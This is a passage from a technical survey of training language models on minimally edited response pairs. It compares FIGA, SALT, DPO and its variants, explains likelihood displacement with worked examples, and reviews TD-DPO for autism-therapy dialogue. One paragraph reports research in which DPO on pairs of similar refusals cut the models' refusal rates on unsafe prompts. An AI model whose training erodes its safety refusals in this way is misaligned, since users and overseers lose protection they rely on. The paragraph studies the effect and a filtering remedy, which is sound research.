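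FIGA's average score is 2.2 points higher than DPO's. TruthfulQA accounts for 46% of that lead and the reward score for another 25%. Without TruthfulQA, FIGA leads DPO by 1.4 points and RRHF, which becomes its closest rival, by about 1 point. FIGA's first place does not depend on the average's odd scaling, which gives the ChatGPT ratings very little weight. If those ratings were also multiplied by ten, FIGA's lead over DPO would grow to 3.8 points.

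TruthfulQA is an unstable basis for a headline result because its scores vary widely with the training method and the amount of data. Supervised fine-tuning cut the starting model's score from 33.7 to 22.0. FIGA scored 26.3 when trained on 4,000 triples, 33.2 on 8,000 and 42.0 on the full set. Over the same range, the average of the other six measures rose only from 32.7 to 33.7, with most of the gain coming by 8,000 triples.

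The reward score raises a different concern because the same reward model selected the training data. Guo and colleagues also chose the supervised fine-tuning baseline's checkpoint by its reward score on the test set, which inflates the baseline's reward score and may have hurt its results on other measures.

The paper's appendix lists the settings 1, 0.5 and 0 twice, with averages of 34.9 and 34.7, without labelling them as repeated runs. If the second entry is a second run and not a misprint, the average is fairly stable but scores on single benchmarks are not. The WinoGender score differs by 2.5 points between the two entries, almost as much as FIGA's lead over DPO on that test. Guo and colleagues also reported several FIGA settings on these benchmarks but ran DPO only with the settings its original paper recommends.

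### Which parts of FIGA matter

Guo and colleagues removed or changed one part of the method at a time. The last column below gives the average of their scores, recomputed without TruthfulQA.

| Version | Average | TruthfulQA | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FIGA | 34.9 | 42.0 | 33.7 |
| No penalty on removed tokens ($\beta=0$) | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.7 |
| Some weight on kept tokens ($\gamma=0.3$) | 33.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
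| No reward filter on the data | 32.1 | 28.8 | 32.6 |
| Reference answers in place of revisions | 31.1 | 26.7 | 31.8 |
| No probability filter on the penalty | 28.1 | 24.0 | 28.8 |
| Alpaca-7B (start) | 31.7 | 33.7 | 31.4 |

The penalty, which is the risky half of the loss, adds only 0.7 points to the average, all from TruthfulQA, and slightly worsens the bias score on CrowS-Pairs. A developer could drop this second sum, train only on the tokens that the reviser added, and still score 1.5 points higher than DPO on average. That version needs no probability filter, because $-\log p$ for an encouraged token has its minimum at $p=1$, and its gradient with respect to the logits shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches 1.

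Minimal revision matters more. When Guo and colleagues trained directly on the reference answers instead of the revisions, the average fell by 3.8 points, to slightly below the starting model. The reference answers made worse training data even though the reward model scored them much higher than the revisions. One explanation is the distribution shift that the revisions were meant to avoid. Another is that token labels lose their meaning when two texts have little in common, because the alignment then marks most words as edited whether or not they affect quality. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

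Edit labels are weak after deletions, where the correct continuation is a kept token, and a positive $\gamma$ should help with this. But when Guo and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.3, the average score fell by 1.9 points. Three quarters of that fall came from TruthfulQA, and MMLU rose slightly. The test also weighted every kept token in the revision, including those before the first edit. Weighting only the kept token after each deletion would test the idea better.

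They also tested whether a strong model could label tokens better than Levenshtein alignment. ChatGPT compared Alpaca's answer with a better one and scored each word from 0 to 5 by how much it improved the answer. With the penalty switched off, training on these scores averaged 31.4, or 31.6 when every word with a nonzero score counted equally, against 34.2 for Levenshtein labels. Without TruthfulQA, the gap is under 1 point. Using reward-model scores to set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also did not help, averaging 33.4.

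### What people thought of the answers

The FIGA paper reports two small human evaluations alongside its benchmarks. In one, three participants checked the model's answers to 20 test prompts for the four faults, before and after FIGA training. Inaccurate answers fell from 20% to 5% (four answers to one), and answers that lacked detail fell from 35% to 10% (seven to two).

In the other evaluation, three people compared FIGA's answers with those of each rival on 30 Vicuna prompts, and the most common verdict decided each comparison. FIGA won 73% (22 of 30) against each of DPO and the untrained Alpaca-7B. If every comparison were a coin flip, at least 22 wins would occur less than 1% of the time. Against supervised fine-tuning FIGA won 57% (17 of 30), and at least 17 wins would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Only ChatGPT beat FIGA, which won 40% of those comparisons.

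The human judgements rank FIGA's rivals differently from the benchmark average. PPO with 85,000 examples had the second-best average, behind FIGA, but lost to FIGA most often, on 83% of prompts. Supervised fine-tuning had a lower average than the starting model, but it tied with CoH as the closest to FIGA among the methods trained on Alpaca. ChatGPT's ratings on Vicuna also favour supervised fine-tuning (8.4) over the larger PPO run (7.9). For the quality of open-ended answers, the evidence supports FIGA over DPO but does not establish a gain over supervised fine-tuning.

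### Corrections from doctors: SALT

SALT appeared a month before FIGA and works on the same principle, although Guo and colleagues claim that FIGA came first. For SALT, Yao and colleagues worked with Abridge AI, whose software drafts clinical notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients. Doctors and scribes corrected the drafts as part of their normal work, with no instructions from the researchers. A typical correction changed "chest pain" to "Denies chest pain." Seventy corrected notes from seven physicians yielded 1,279 training examples. On average, the corrections changed about 6% of the tokens, far fewer than ChatGPT changed for FIGA.

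SALT trains on every token of both texts. It applies the unlikelihood loss $-\log(1-p)$ to tokens that the editor removed and the ordinary loss $-\log p$ to all others, including kept tokens, which it treats as verified by the editor. (The printed formula for the edited summary penalises the tokens that the editor added, which contradicts the method's stated aims and is probably a misprint.) SALT encourages kept tokens, whereas FIGA ignores them. Ignoring them worked better in Guo and colleagues' own test, but the best choice may depend on how good the original text was. Guo and colleagues deliberately collected low-scoring responses for FIGA, while most of a clinical draft was already acceptable.

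Yao and colleagues started from T5-small, a summarisation model trained on earlier notes, and measured ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words with the doctors' corrected summaries. Plain supervised training on the corrected summaries gave 57.8, and adding the removed tokens with SALT gave 58.4. The 95% confidence intervals over five random samples of training data, ±0.3 and ±0.6, overlap. Mixing in some of the model's earlier training data helped more, raising plain supervised training to 59.6. SALT reached 60.4 with this mixture, in which the older examples also received token labels.

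They also counted how often the new summaries contained words that editors had removed from or added to the old ones. Compared with plain supervised training, the unlikelihood penalty alone cut the removed words by 17%, but it also cut the added words by 18%. Full SALT cut removed words by 5% and added words by 7%. It did better on medical terms, producing 7% more of the added ones and 1% fewer of the removed ones. The unlikelihood penalty can evidently make a model avoid particular words without making it choose the right replacements.

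On T5-large, SALT scored slightly below plain supervised training, 63.5 against 64.3. The corrections in that experiment were still to drafts written by T5-small. This may explain the reversal, because penalizing a model for mistakes it would not have made teaches it little.

Yao and colleagues compared SALT with DPO once, training a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model on the same corrections. SALT reached a ROUGE-1 of 39.4, compared with 38.1 for plain supervised training and 37.9 and 37.2 for DPO at the two values of $\beta$ they tried. The next section discusses why DPO struggles with such similar pairs.

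Yao and colleagues also tested SALT with reference summaries that people had written independently, not as corrections of the model's summaries. When they aligned the two sets of summaries, 46% of the tokens counted as changed. To make training stable, they stopped penalising isolated tokens, which are often punctuation or plural endings, and discarded pairs that differed too much. These steps reduced the share to 19% and removed about a fifth of the data. On held-out clinical conversations and news articles, SALT with these labels beat plain supervised training by only 0.5 to 0.6 points of ROUGE-1. FIGA's decline with unrevised references also suggests that such texts give less useful labels, though FIGA had no comparable clean-up step.

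### The forerunner, and use since 2023

FIGA took the idea of Levenshtein alignment from *Second Thoughts are Best* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022). That method also starts from pairs of texts, one that violates a human value and one that respects it, and works out the edits that lead from one to the other. But it trains the model to write out the chain of edits itself, so that it can repair a bad answer step by step, and then refines the model with reinforcement learning. The refinement includes an unlikelihood term with a penalty for moving away from the original model, a kind of penalty that FIGA omits. Showing the edits also lets a person inspect and correct them. However, the model must produce the edits as well as the answer every time it is used, whereas a model trained with FIGA answers directly.

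No independent replication of FIGA seems to have appeared by 2026. Replication should be possible, since Guo and colleagues released the data, including Alpaca's response, the revision and the reference answer for each prompt. Their code is harder to use because it requires replacing files inside the transformers library, and the instructions specify a version of PyTorch from 2023. FIGA's labelling scheme has lasted better than its loss. *Projected Distillation* (Deshmukh and colleagues) uses the scheme with a different training objective. Other recent token-level work builds on DPO, including *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

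## Why can standard DPO fail on minimally edited pairs?

The standard DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of two whole responses. When the responses are nearly identical, a few tokens have to produce that gap, and the better response can lose probability while the gap widens. This may be why DPO scored slightly below plain supervised training when Yao and colleagues tried it on doctors' small corrections.

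### What cancels and what does not

Suppose the two responses agree up to the first edit at position $f$, and let $s$ stand for the prompt plus this shared opening. After $s$, the revision continues with token $c$ and the original with token $r$. In the Apollo pair, $s$ ends in "Apollo 11 landed", $c$ is "on" and $r$ is "in". With $a^+_t$ and $a^-_t$ for the token log-ratios in the revision and the original, the DPO margin is

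$$\frac{m}{\beta}=\underbrace{0}_{\text{before the edit}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(r\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid s)}}_{\text{at the first edit}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t>f}a^+_t-\sum_{t>f}a^-_t}_{\text{after it}}$$

The tokens both responses share before the first edit cancel exactly in the DPO margin, because each token's log-ratio is added for the preferred response and subtracted for the rejected one.

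At the first edit, the loss compares two tokens in the same context, which is already a token-level preference even without token labels. Gradient descent raises the logit of "on" and lowers the logit of "in" with the same strength, $\beta\sigma(-m)$, and the gradient on every other logit in that context is zero. If training could move these logits independently, the log-probability of "on" would rise at a rate proportional to $1-p_c+p_r$, which is never negative. DPO also handles a deletion well if it is the first edit. If the reviser had only removed "as everyone knows", the loss would compare "and" with "as" straight after the comma, a comparison that FIGA's loss leaves out.

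After the first edit, the gradients no longer cancel even for tokens that both responses share. Suppose the model gives "July" a probability of 0.95 after "landed on 20" in the revision and 0.50 after "landed in" in the original. The gradient on a token's logit scales with $1-p$, so DPO raises the logit of "July" in the revision with strength $0.05\,\beta\sigma(-m)$ and lowers it in the original with strength $0.50\,\beta\sigma(-m)$. The same parameters produce both predictions, and the contexts are similar, so each update partly affects the other prediction. If the effects overlapped completely, the net update would lower the logit with strength $0.45\,\beta\sigma(-m)$, and "July" would become less likely in the corrected sentence too.

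Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, analyzed a pair of responses that differ in one token in the middle. They assumed that the shared tokens after the edit are more likely in the chosen response. In their simplified model, one DPO step leaves the probability of the tokens before the edit unchanged, raises the probability of the chosen token at the edit, and lowers the probability of every shared token after it. The chosen response therefore loses more probability when the shared ending is longer.

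They then trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, using pairs that differed in one word. The chosen response's log-probability rose when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative". It fell when both answers continued with "sentiment", and fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients of the two contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients of some shared words were almost identical across the two responses.

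The assumption about kept tokens may not hold for corrections of a model's own output. The model wrote those tokens to follow the original text, so some of them will be more likely after that text than after the revision. DPO would then raise the probability of such tokens on net, and the shared ending would do less damage than the GPT-2 experiment suggests.

Even the shared opening is not entirely safe, because the cancellation applies to the loss and not to the model's predictions. An update that changes the tokens after "Apollo 11 landed" also changes parameters that the opening depends on. Yuan and colleagues give a general condition that covers all these effects. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. After one small step, the chosen log-probability changes by an amount proportional to

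$$\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$$

The inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ measures how much the two gradients align. The chosen response becomes more likely only if this inner product is smaller than the squared length of $g_w$. The inner product tends to be large when the two responses share most of their words.

### The loss can fall while the chosen token loses probability

The table shows two possible outcomes at the first edit, with $\beta=1$ and a reference model that gives both tokens a probability of 0.40.

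| | Chosen token | Rejected token | All other tokens | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.095 |
| Outcome B | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.095 |

In both outcomes the chosen token ends up ten times as likely as the rejected one, so $m=\log 10\approx 2.30$ and the loss is $\log(1+1/10)\approx 0.095$. A developer would want outcome B. In outcome A the model is half as likely as before to write the correct token, and 78% of the probability is now on words that appear in neither response.

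A small $\beta$ makes this worse. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the tenfold ratio lowers the loss only to 0.585, and the gradient coefficient $\sigma(-m)$ is still 89% of its starting value. To bring the loss down to 0.095, the chosen response would have to become $10^{10}$ times as likely relative to the rejected one. Two unrelated answers of 100 tokens each could reach that ratio if every token's log-probability shifted by about 0.12 in the right direction. In a minimally edited pair, the whole change has to come from the few edited tokens and any differences that arise in the log-probabilities of the kept ones.

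*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the chosen and rejected responses may both lose probability under DPO, even when their ratio moves the right way. Rafailov and colleagues described the DPO gradient as increasing the likelihood of the chosen response and decreasing that of the rejected one, which is true of its two terms taken separately.

This also happens with ordinary pairs. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF. Between the first epoch and the thousandth, the average log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for the chosen responses and from −258.9 to −436.9 for the rejected ones. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that both also fell on Pythia-410M, another small model. The derivation above gives a reason to expect a stronger effect when the two responses are nearly identical.

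### Why the chosen token itself can fall

If the model's logits could move independently, outcome A would never occur at the first edit, because the chosen token would always gain probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) explains why it does occur in real models. The paper names this phenomenon likelihood displacement, defined as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss falls. It calls the displacement benign if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

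A language model encodes the text so far as a vector, called the hidden representation. Each vocabulary token has its own unembedding vector, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two vectors. A DPO step on a pair that differs in one token moves the hidden representation in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar in meaning, their vectors are similar, and the subtraction removes most of what they share. Moving in the remaining direction may raise a third token's logit more than the chosen token's.

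An invented example with two-number vectors shows the effect. Suppose the chosen token "No" has the vector (2, 0), the rejected token "Never" has (2, −1), and "Yes" has (−1, 3). The hidden representation starts at (1, 0), and each step adds the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which is (0, 1).

| | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" | DPO loss ($\beta=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.693 |
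| One step | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.313 |
| Two steps | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.127 |

The steps leave the logit of "No" unchanged and lower that of "Never", as the loss requires, but they also raise the logit of "Yes" by 3 each time, so "No" can lose probability. Razin and colleagues proved that the chosen token never loses probability if the hidden representation stays fixed and training changes only the unembedding vectors.

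They observed the same pattern in real models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they ran DPO separately on each of ten prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability at any point in training, averaged over the ten runs.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Notable gains |
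|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

The last row is harmless because the model still agrees with the statement. The other rows include changes of meaning, which come from pairs whose two tokens mean nearly the same thing. Many corrections produce such pairs, because revisers often replace a word with a slightly better one.

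In these runs, supervised fine-tuning had already made the chosen tokens very likely, so their probabilities had little room to rise, whereas in a correction of the model's own text, the rejected token is often the likely one. Razin and colleagues found similar falls in base models without the fine-tuning, so high starting probabilities don't fully explain the falls.

### Edit distance or hidden similarity

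The *Smaug* paper by Pal and colleagues (2024) had already connected displacement with preference pairs that are a small edit distance apart. Razin and colleagues accept that it showed this in controlled settings, but deny that edit distance predicts displacement more generally. They propose a score based on hidden representations instead. Let $S^+$ be the sum of the hidden representations from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $S^-$ the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

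$$\text{CHES}=\langle S^+,S^-\rangle-\lVert S^+\rVert^2$$

Their theory predicts more displacement for pairs with higher scores. To test this, they scored all pairs in the public preference datasets UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, and took subsets of 512 pairs at the lowest, 25th, 50th, 75th and highest percentiles. They ran DPO on each subset and measured the change in the chosen responses' log-probability. They then repeated this with pairs ranked by edit distance divided by length.

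On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher CHES scores showed more severe displacement in every model tested, from 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the lowest-scoring subsets, the chosen responses became more likely. Edit distance had no such relationship with displacement. In almost all subsets selected by edit distance, the chosen responses became more likely, and the few decreases in probability were small.

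This is good evidence against edit distance as a general predictor, but weaker evidence about deliberate minimal edits. UltraFeedback contains answers that different models wrote independently. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, measured an average token overlap of only 18% in the pairs they took from it. Ranking such pairs by edit distance mostly separates dissimilar pairs from even more dissimilar ones.

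Edit distance is also of little use within a collection of corrections, because every pair has a small one. A score that depends on the model could still distinguish a swap of "Sure" for "Yes" from a swap of "1968" for "1969". CHES depends on the model, but length can distort it. It equals zero when the summed hidden representations of the two responses are identical, yet an unrelated rejected response can score well above zero just because it is long, since hidden representations in current models nearly always have positive inner products. Razin and colleagues noticed this bias and filtered data with a version that averages over length.

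"Unintentional Unalignment" reports an experiment in which Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and another model marked refusals as preferable. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the preference was between two similar texts. DPO was supposed to make the models refuse more often, but on the training prompts the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-averaged CHES, a measure of how similar the model's hidden embeddings of the two responses are, raised the refusal rate instead.

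Filtering out similar pairs is an awkward remedy for corrections, because revisers deliberately keep the two texts similar. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that pairs that are hard to tell apart may still hold useful local information, even if a margin-based loss cannot use them directly. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also opposes discarding pairs that cause displacement. Its method, MixDPO, keeps the difficult pairs in a training curriculum. On UltraFeedback with LLaMA-3-8B, it outperformed two repairs to the loss, DPO-Positive and the addition of a supervised term on the chosen response. In the refusal experiment, adding a supervised term had also prevented the fall, but it raised refusals less than filtering did.

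### DPO-Positive and a token-level alternative

Pal and colleagues introduced DPO-Positive in *Smaug* to stop the chosen response from falling below its starting probability. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(m-\lambda\max(0,-R(y_w))\bigr)$$

The penalty is zero when the chosen response is at least as likely as it is under the reference model. In outcome A above, the chosen token's probability has halved, so $-R(y_w)=\log 2\approx 0.69$. With $\lambda=5$, the loss rises from 0.693 to 1.435, whereas without the penalty it would fall to 0.095. Any $\lambda$ above about 3.3 gives outcome A a higher loss than no training. Outcome B incurs no penalty.

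When the penalty is active, the gradient weights the chosen response by $\beta+\lambda$ and the rejected one by $\beta$. The chosen response then gains probability if the overlap $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is below $(1+\lambda/\beta)\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, a much looser condition than DPO's. The gradients on the shared opening tokens also no longer cancel, so these tokens get a net upward push, as in supervised fine-tuning.

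DPO-Positive does not need token labels, but its penalty depends on the log-ratio of the whole chosen response, so a gain on the kept tokens can offset a loss on the corrected one. In the Apollo revision, "1969" could become less likely without any penalty if "and Neil Armstrong commanded it" became more likely by the same amount.

*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) protects individual tokens instead. Its task is to extract labelled records from text as JSON, where a right and a wrong answer often differ by a single label. Each rejected answer is a correct answer with a small change: a label swapped for one that the model often confuses with it, a record added or removed, or a link between records altered. TAB-PO adds a supervised term to the DPO loss for those tokens of the correct answer to which the model currently gives a probability below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and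 the probabilities invented for the FIGA example, the term would apply to "on", "20" and "1969". It would also apply to any unedited token with a probability below 0.5, because it selects tokens by probability and not by edit.

The table shows their results on PV-Miner, a dataset of clinical communication. The figures are F1 scores for the main label of each record, averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model found.

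| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | DPO-Positive | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 73.4 | 68.3 | 69.8 | 78.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.4 | 75.7 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.1 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.7 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.7 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 85.0 |

DPO made four of the six models worse than supervised fine-tuning alone. DPO-Positive improved on DPO by 1.5 points for the smallest model and by less than 0.3 for the others. TAB-PO beat both on every model, though by less at 70 billion parameters. Part of its gain may come from further supervised training on correct answers. However, Fodeh and colleagues report worse results when the threshold was too permissive, and a more permissive threshold would presumably bring the extra term closer to training on the whole answer.

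### Anchored preference optimization

The DPO margin leaves open whether the chosen response should become more or less likely. For D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, the right answer depends on how good the chosen responses are compared with what the model already writes. Their method, anchored preference optimization (APO), is a family of losses that specify the direction. The two main variants are

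$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(\beta R(y_w))+\sigma(\beta R(y_l))$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(\beta R(y_w))-\sigma\bigl(\beta R(y_w)-\beta R(y_l)\bigr)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and suits chosen responses that are better than the model's own. APO-down lowers both, the rejected one more, and is meant for data from weaker models. A third variant adapts Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) to pairs. It separates chosen from rejected log-ratios at the model's average drift from the reference model instead of at zero.

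In APO-zero, the push on each response depends only on that response's own log-ratio. Its strength is $\beta\delta(\beta R(y))$, where $\delta(z)=\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ peaks at 0.25 when $z=0$ and shrinks as the response moves away from its starting probability. At the first training step both pushes have strength $0.25\beta$, so the update has the same direction as DPO's, but the methods differ later. For example, if $\beta R(y_w)$ has reached 0.5 and $\beta R(y_l)$ has reached −2, the push is $0.235\beta$ on the chosen response and $0.105\beta$ on the rejected one. The curves that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recorded on held-out pairs are consistent with this, since DPO first behaved like APO-zero, with high log-ratios, and then followed APO-down towards low ones.

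They tested the losses on data from their own revision method, contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR). Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and GPT-4-turbo revised each answer for clarity, correctness and engagement while keeping most of it. Each original and its revision formed a pair. The revisions were not very minimal. Token overlap within a pair averaged 43%, compared with 39% for two answers that Llama wrote independently to the same prompt.

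For comparison, they built three other datasets from the same prompts. In the first, a judge ranked pairs of Llama's own answers, and in the second, it ranked pairs of answers from other models. In the third, a fresh answer from GPT-4-turbo is labeled as better than Llama's. They trained Llama for 18 epochs with each loss and tested it after every epoch on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the average change in score over the 18 epochs, in percentage points, on the June and August 2024 versions of the test.

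| Training pairs | Token overlap | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revisions | 43% | −1.7 / 2.8 | 2.9 / 4.4 | −5.2 / −3.6 |
| Two Llama answers, judged | 39% | 0.6 / 2.7 | 0.0 / 2.2 | 1.6 / 3.1 |
| Two answers from other models, judged | 18% | −0.7 / 2.9 | −2.0 / 1.3 | 0.6 / 3.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo's answer over Llama's | 24% | −6.9 / −4.4 | −2.7 / −12.0 | −12.5 / 0.2 |

The paper's headline gain of 7.65 points comes from the best single epoch of APO-zero on CLAIR, as measured on the June test itself, so the averages are more reliable. That combination still has the highest average on both versions. Under DPO, the revisions did no better than judged pairs of Llama's own answers, and possibly worse on the June test, so the advantage of revised pairs depended on the loss. In the last row, GPT-4-turbo also wrote the better text, yet every one of these losses did badly on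 at least one version of the test, which supports revision over replacement. The ranking was different on AlpacaEval, a separate benchmark that uses a model as judge. Judged pairs with APO-down gained 7.6 points there, and CLAIR with APO-zero gained 5.1.

### Repairs that need the location of the edit

APO and DPO-Positive use only the whole-response label. TAB-PO's term uses the model's probabilities, and CHES filtering uses its hidden representations. The DPO loss is based on a measure of how far the model drifts from the reference model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes that measure, which doesn't require token labels either.

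Other fixes leave the unchanged tokens after the edit out of the comparison, which requires knowing where the edit is. Step-DPO, as *GAW-PO* describes it, finds the first wrong step in a solution and contrasts a correct and an incorrect continuation from that point. Both continuations follow the same correct text, so their first differing tokens share a context, and the later part of the solution is left out. An improvement chain also isolates one correction at a time, but its pairs still include the shared ending, and CH-Wang and colleagues saw standard DPO degenerate on them.

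Edit weights have a similar effect within the full response. If kept tokens have zero weight, the loss no longer pushes "July" down in the original sentence. Lai and colleagues do this partially by reducing the weight of kept tokens in the rejected response. Edit weights do not address the cause that Razin and colleagues identified, because a pair such as "Sure" and "Yes" consists entirely of edited tokens and would have the same gradient as under plain DPO. Preventing displacement in such pairs requires a constraint on the chosen token's own probability.

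## How can edit labels be built into the DPO loss?

An edit-weighted DPO loss multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight that depends on whether the reviser changed the token. With $w^+_t$ for the weights in the chosen response and $w^-_t$ for those in the rejected response, the general form is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m_w),\qquad m_w=\beta\Bigl(\sum_t w^+_t a^+_t-\sum_t w^-_t a^-_t\Bigr)$$

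Plain DPO sets every weight to 1. Gradient descent on the weighted loss pushes a token's log-probability up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one, with coefficient $\beta\sigma(-m_w)w_t$, so the weight works like a separate $\beta$ for that token. Hard masking gives kept tokens zero weight, and soft weighting gives them a small positive weight. Under both, the factor $\sigma(-m_w)$ still shrinks the updates once the model ranks the pair correctly, whereas FIGA's loss has no such factor.

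### What the weights cost in theory

DPO's derivation equates the reward of a whole response with $\beta$ times its log-ratio, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The weighted sum is instead the logarithm of a product in which each token's probability ratio has its own exponent. It is not the log-ratio of a whole response, because probabilities raised to unequal exponents do not add up to one across all possible responses. The weights also depend on the other response in the pair, so the same response can get different scores, whereas a reward function gives each response a single score. For example, the faulty Apollo sentence gets one score when paired with a correction that changes only the year and another when paired with a correction that rewrites half the sentence.

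The token-by-token derivation of DPO by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues shows where the terms stop cancelling. Let $r_t$ be a token's own reward and $V_t$ the expected future reward after token $t$, with $V_0$ the value before the first token and $V_T=0$ after the last. At the optimum $\beta a_t=r_t+V_t-V_{t-1}$. With equal weights the $V$ terms cancel in sequence and leave only $-V_0$, which depends on the prompt and is the same for both responses. With unequal weights the sum becomes

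$$\sum_t w_t\,\beta a_t=\sum_t w_t r_t-w_1V_0+\sum_{t<T}(w_t-w_{t+1})V_t$$

A value term does not cancel wherever the weight changes, which happens at every border between kept and edited text. The model that minimizes the weighted loss is therefore not guaranteed to maximize the RLHF objective. Researchers have generally put the weights directly into the DPO formula and justified them with experiments.

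### TD-DPO's pairs and weights

The fullest set of such experiments comes from Lai and colleagues, who developed TD-DPO for autism therapy dialogue. They build the training pairs with a method called minimal edit data augmentation (MEDA). First, GPT-4.1 replaces the child's last reply in a real dialogue with one that tempts the therapist to give in. It writes two replacements per dialogue, a factual error (the child says that apples are blue) and an evasion (the child asks for candy). A "doctor" model, which is Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on about 8,000 therapy dialogues, then answers the new reply. Finally, GPT-4.1 judges that answer and edits it as little as possible to produce the other response in the pair. If the doctor model gave in, its answer becomes the rejected response, and GPT-4.1 repairs it to make the chosen one. If the doctor model held firm, its answer becomes the chosen response,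 and GPT-4.1 spoils it to make the rejected one.

One response in every pair therefore comes from the doctor model. GPT-4.1 writes the better response in some pairs and the worse one in others, so its style alone does not indicate which response is better. Lai and colleagues made 1,000 training pairs from 500 dialogues and 200 test pairs from another 100. After an expert's review, 912 training pairs and 182 test pairs remained.

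TD-DPO gives every token of the chosen response a weight of 1. In the rejected response, edited tokens have a weight of 2 and kept tokens a weight of 0.5. With these weights, the six removed tokens in the Apollo pair would total 12 and the eleven kept tokens 5.5, raising the edits' share of the downward weight from 35% to 69%. Lai and colleagues found these values by grid search. Results got worse when the edited weight was much higher or the kept weight was close to zero. They describe no validation set, so they probably ran the search on the 182 test prompts, which would inflate TD-DPO's results slightly.

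### How much TD-DPO gains

On Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4.1 judged that 92.31% of TD-DPO's replies did not give in to the child, against 86.81% for DPO. The gap is ten replies (168 against 158), or about 1.7 standard errors assuming the two sets of replies are independent. This result alone is weak evidence, but the gap was 18 replies on Llama3-Chinese-8B and 17 on Yi-1.5-9B, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. OTPO, which weights tokens without using edits, came closest on Qwen at 90.1%. More supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone reached only 68.1%, so most of the gain depends on contrasting good replies with bad ones.

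The editor also affected the result. TD-DPO reached 89.6% when DeepSeek-V3 replaced GPT-4.1 in the final rewriting step, and 85.7% with the open model Qwen2.5-32B, slightly below plain DPO on GPT-4.1's pairs. Edit weights evidently also depend on the edits being small. Without the instruction to edit minimally, the average similarity within a training pair fell from 37% to 22%, and TD-DPO's score fell to 87.9%. Its lead over DPO shrank from ten replies to seven, and OTPO overtook it at 89.0%.

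Lai and colleagues also trained on a public dataset about user suggestions in multiple-choice questions, where a model should accept correct suggestions and reject wrong ones. TD-DPO scored 73.5% and DPO 70.8%, a difference of about seven answers on a test set of roughly 250. The two responses in each pair mostly differ in which option they choose, which leaves fewer differences for edit weights to emphasize.

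### Stopping, repetition and drift

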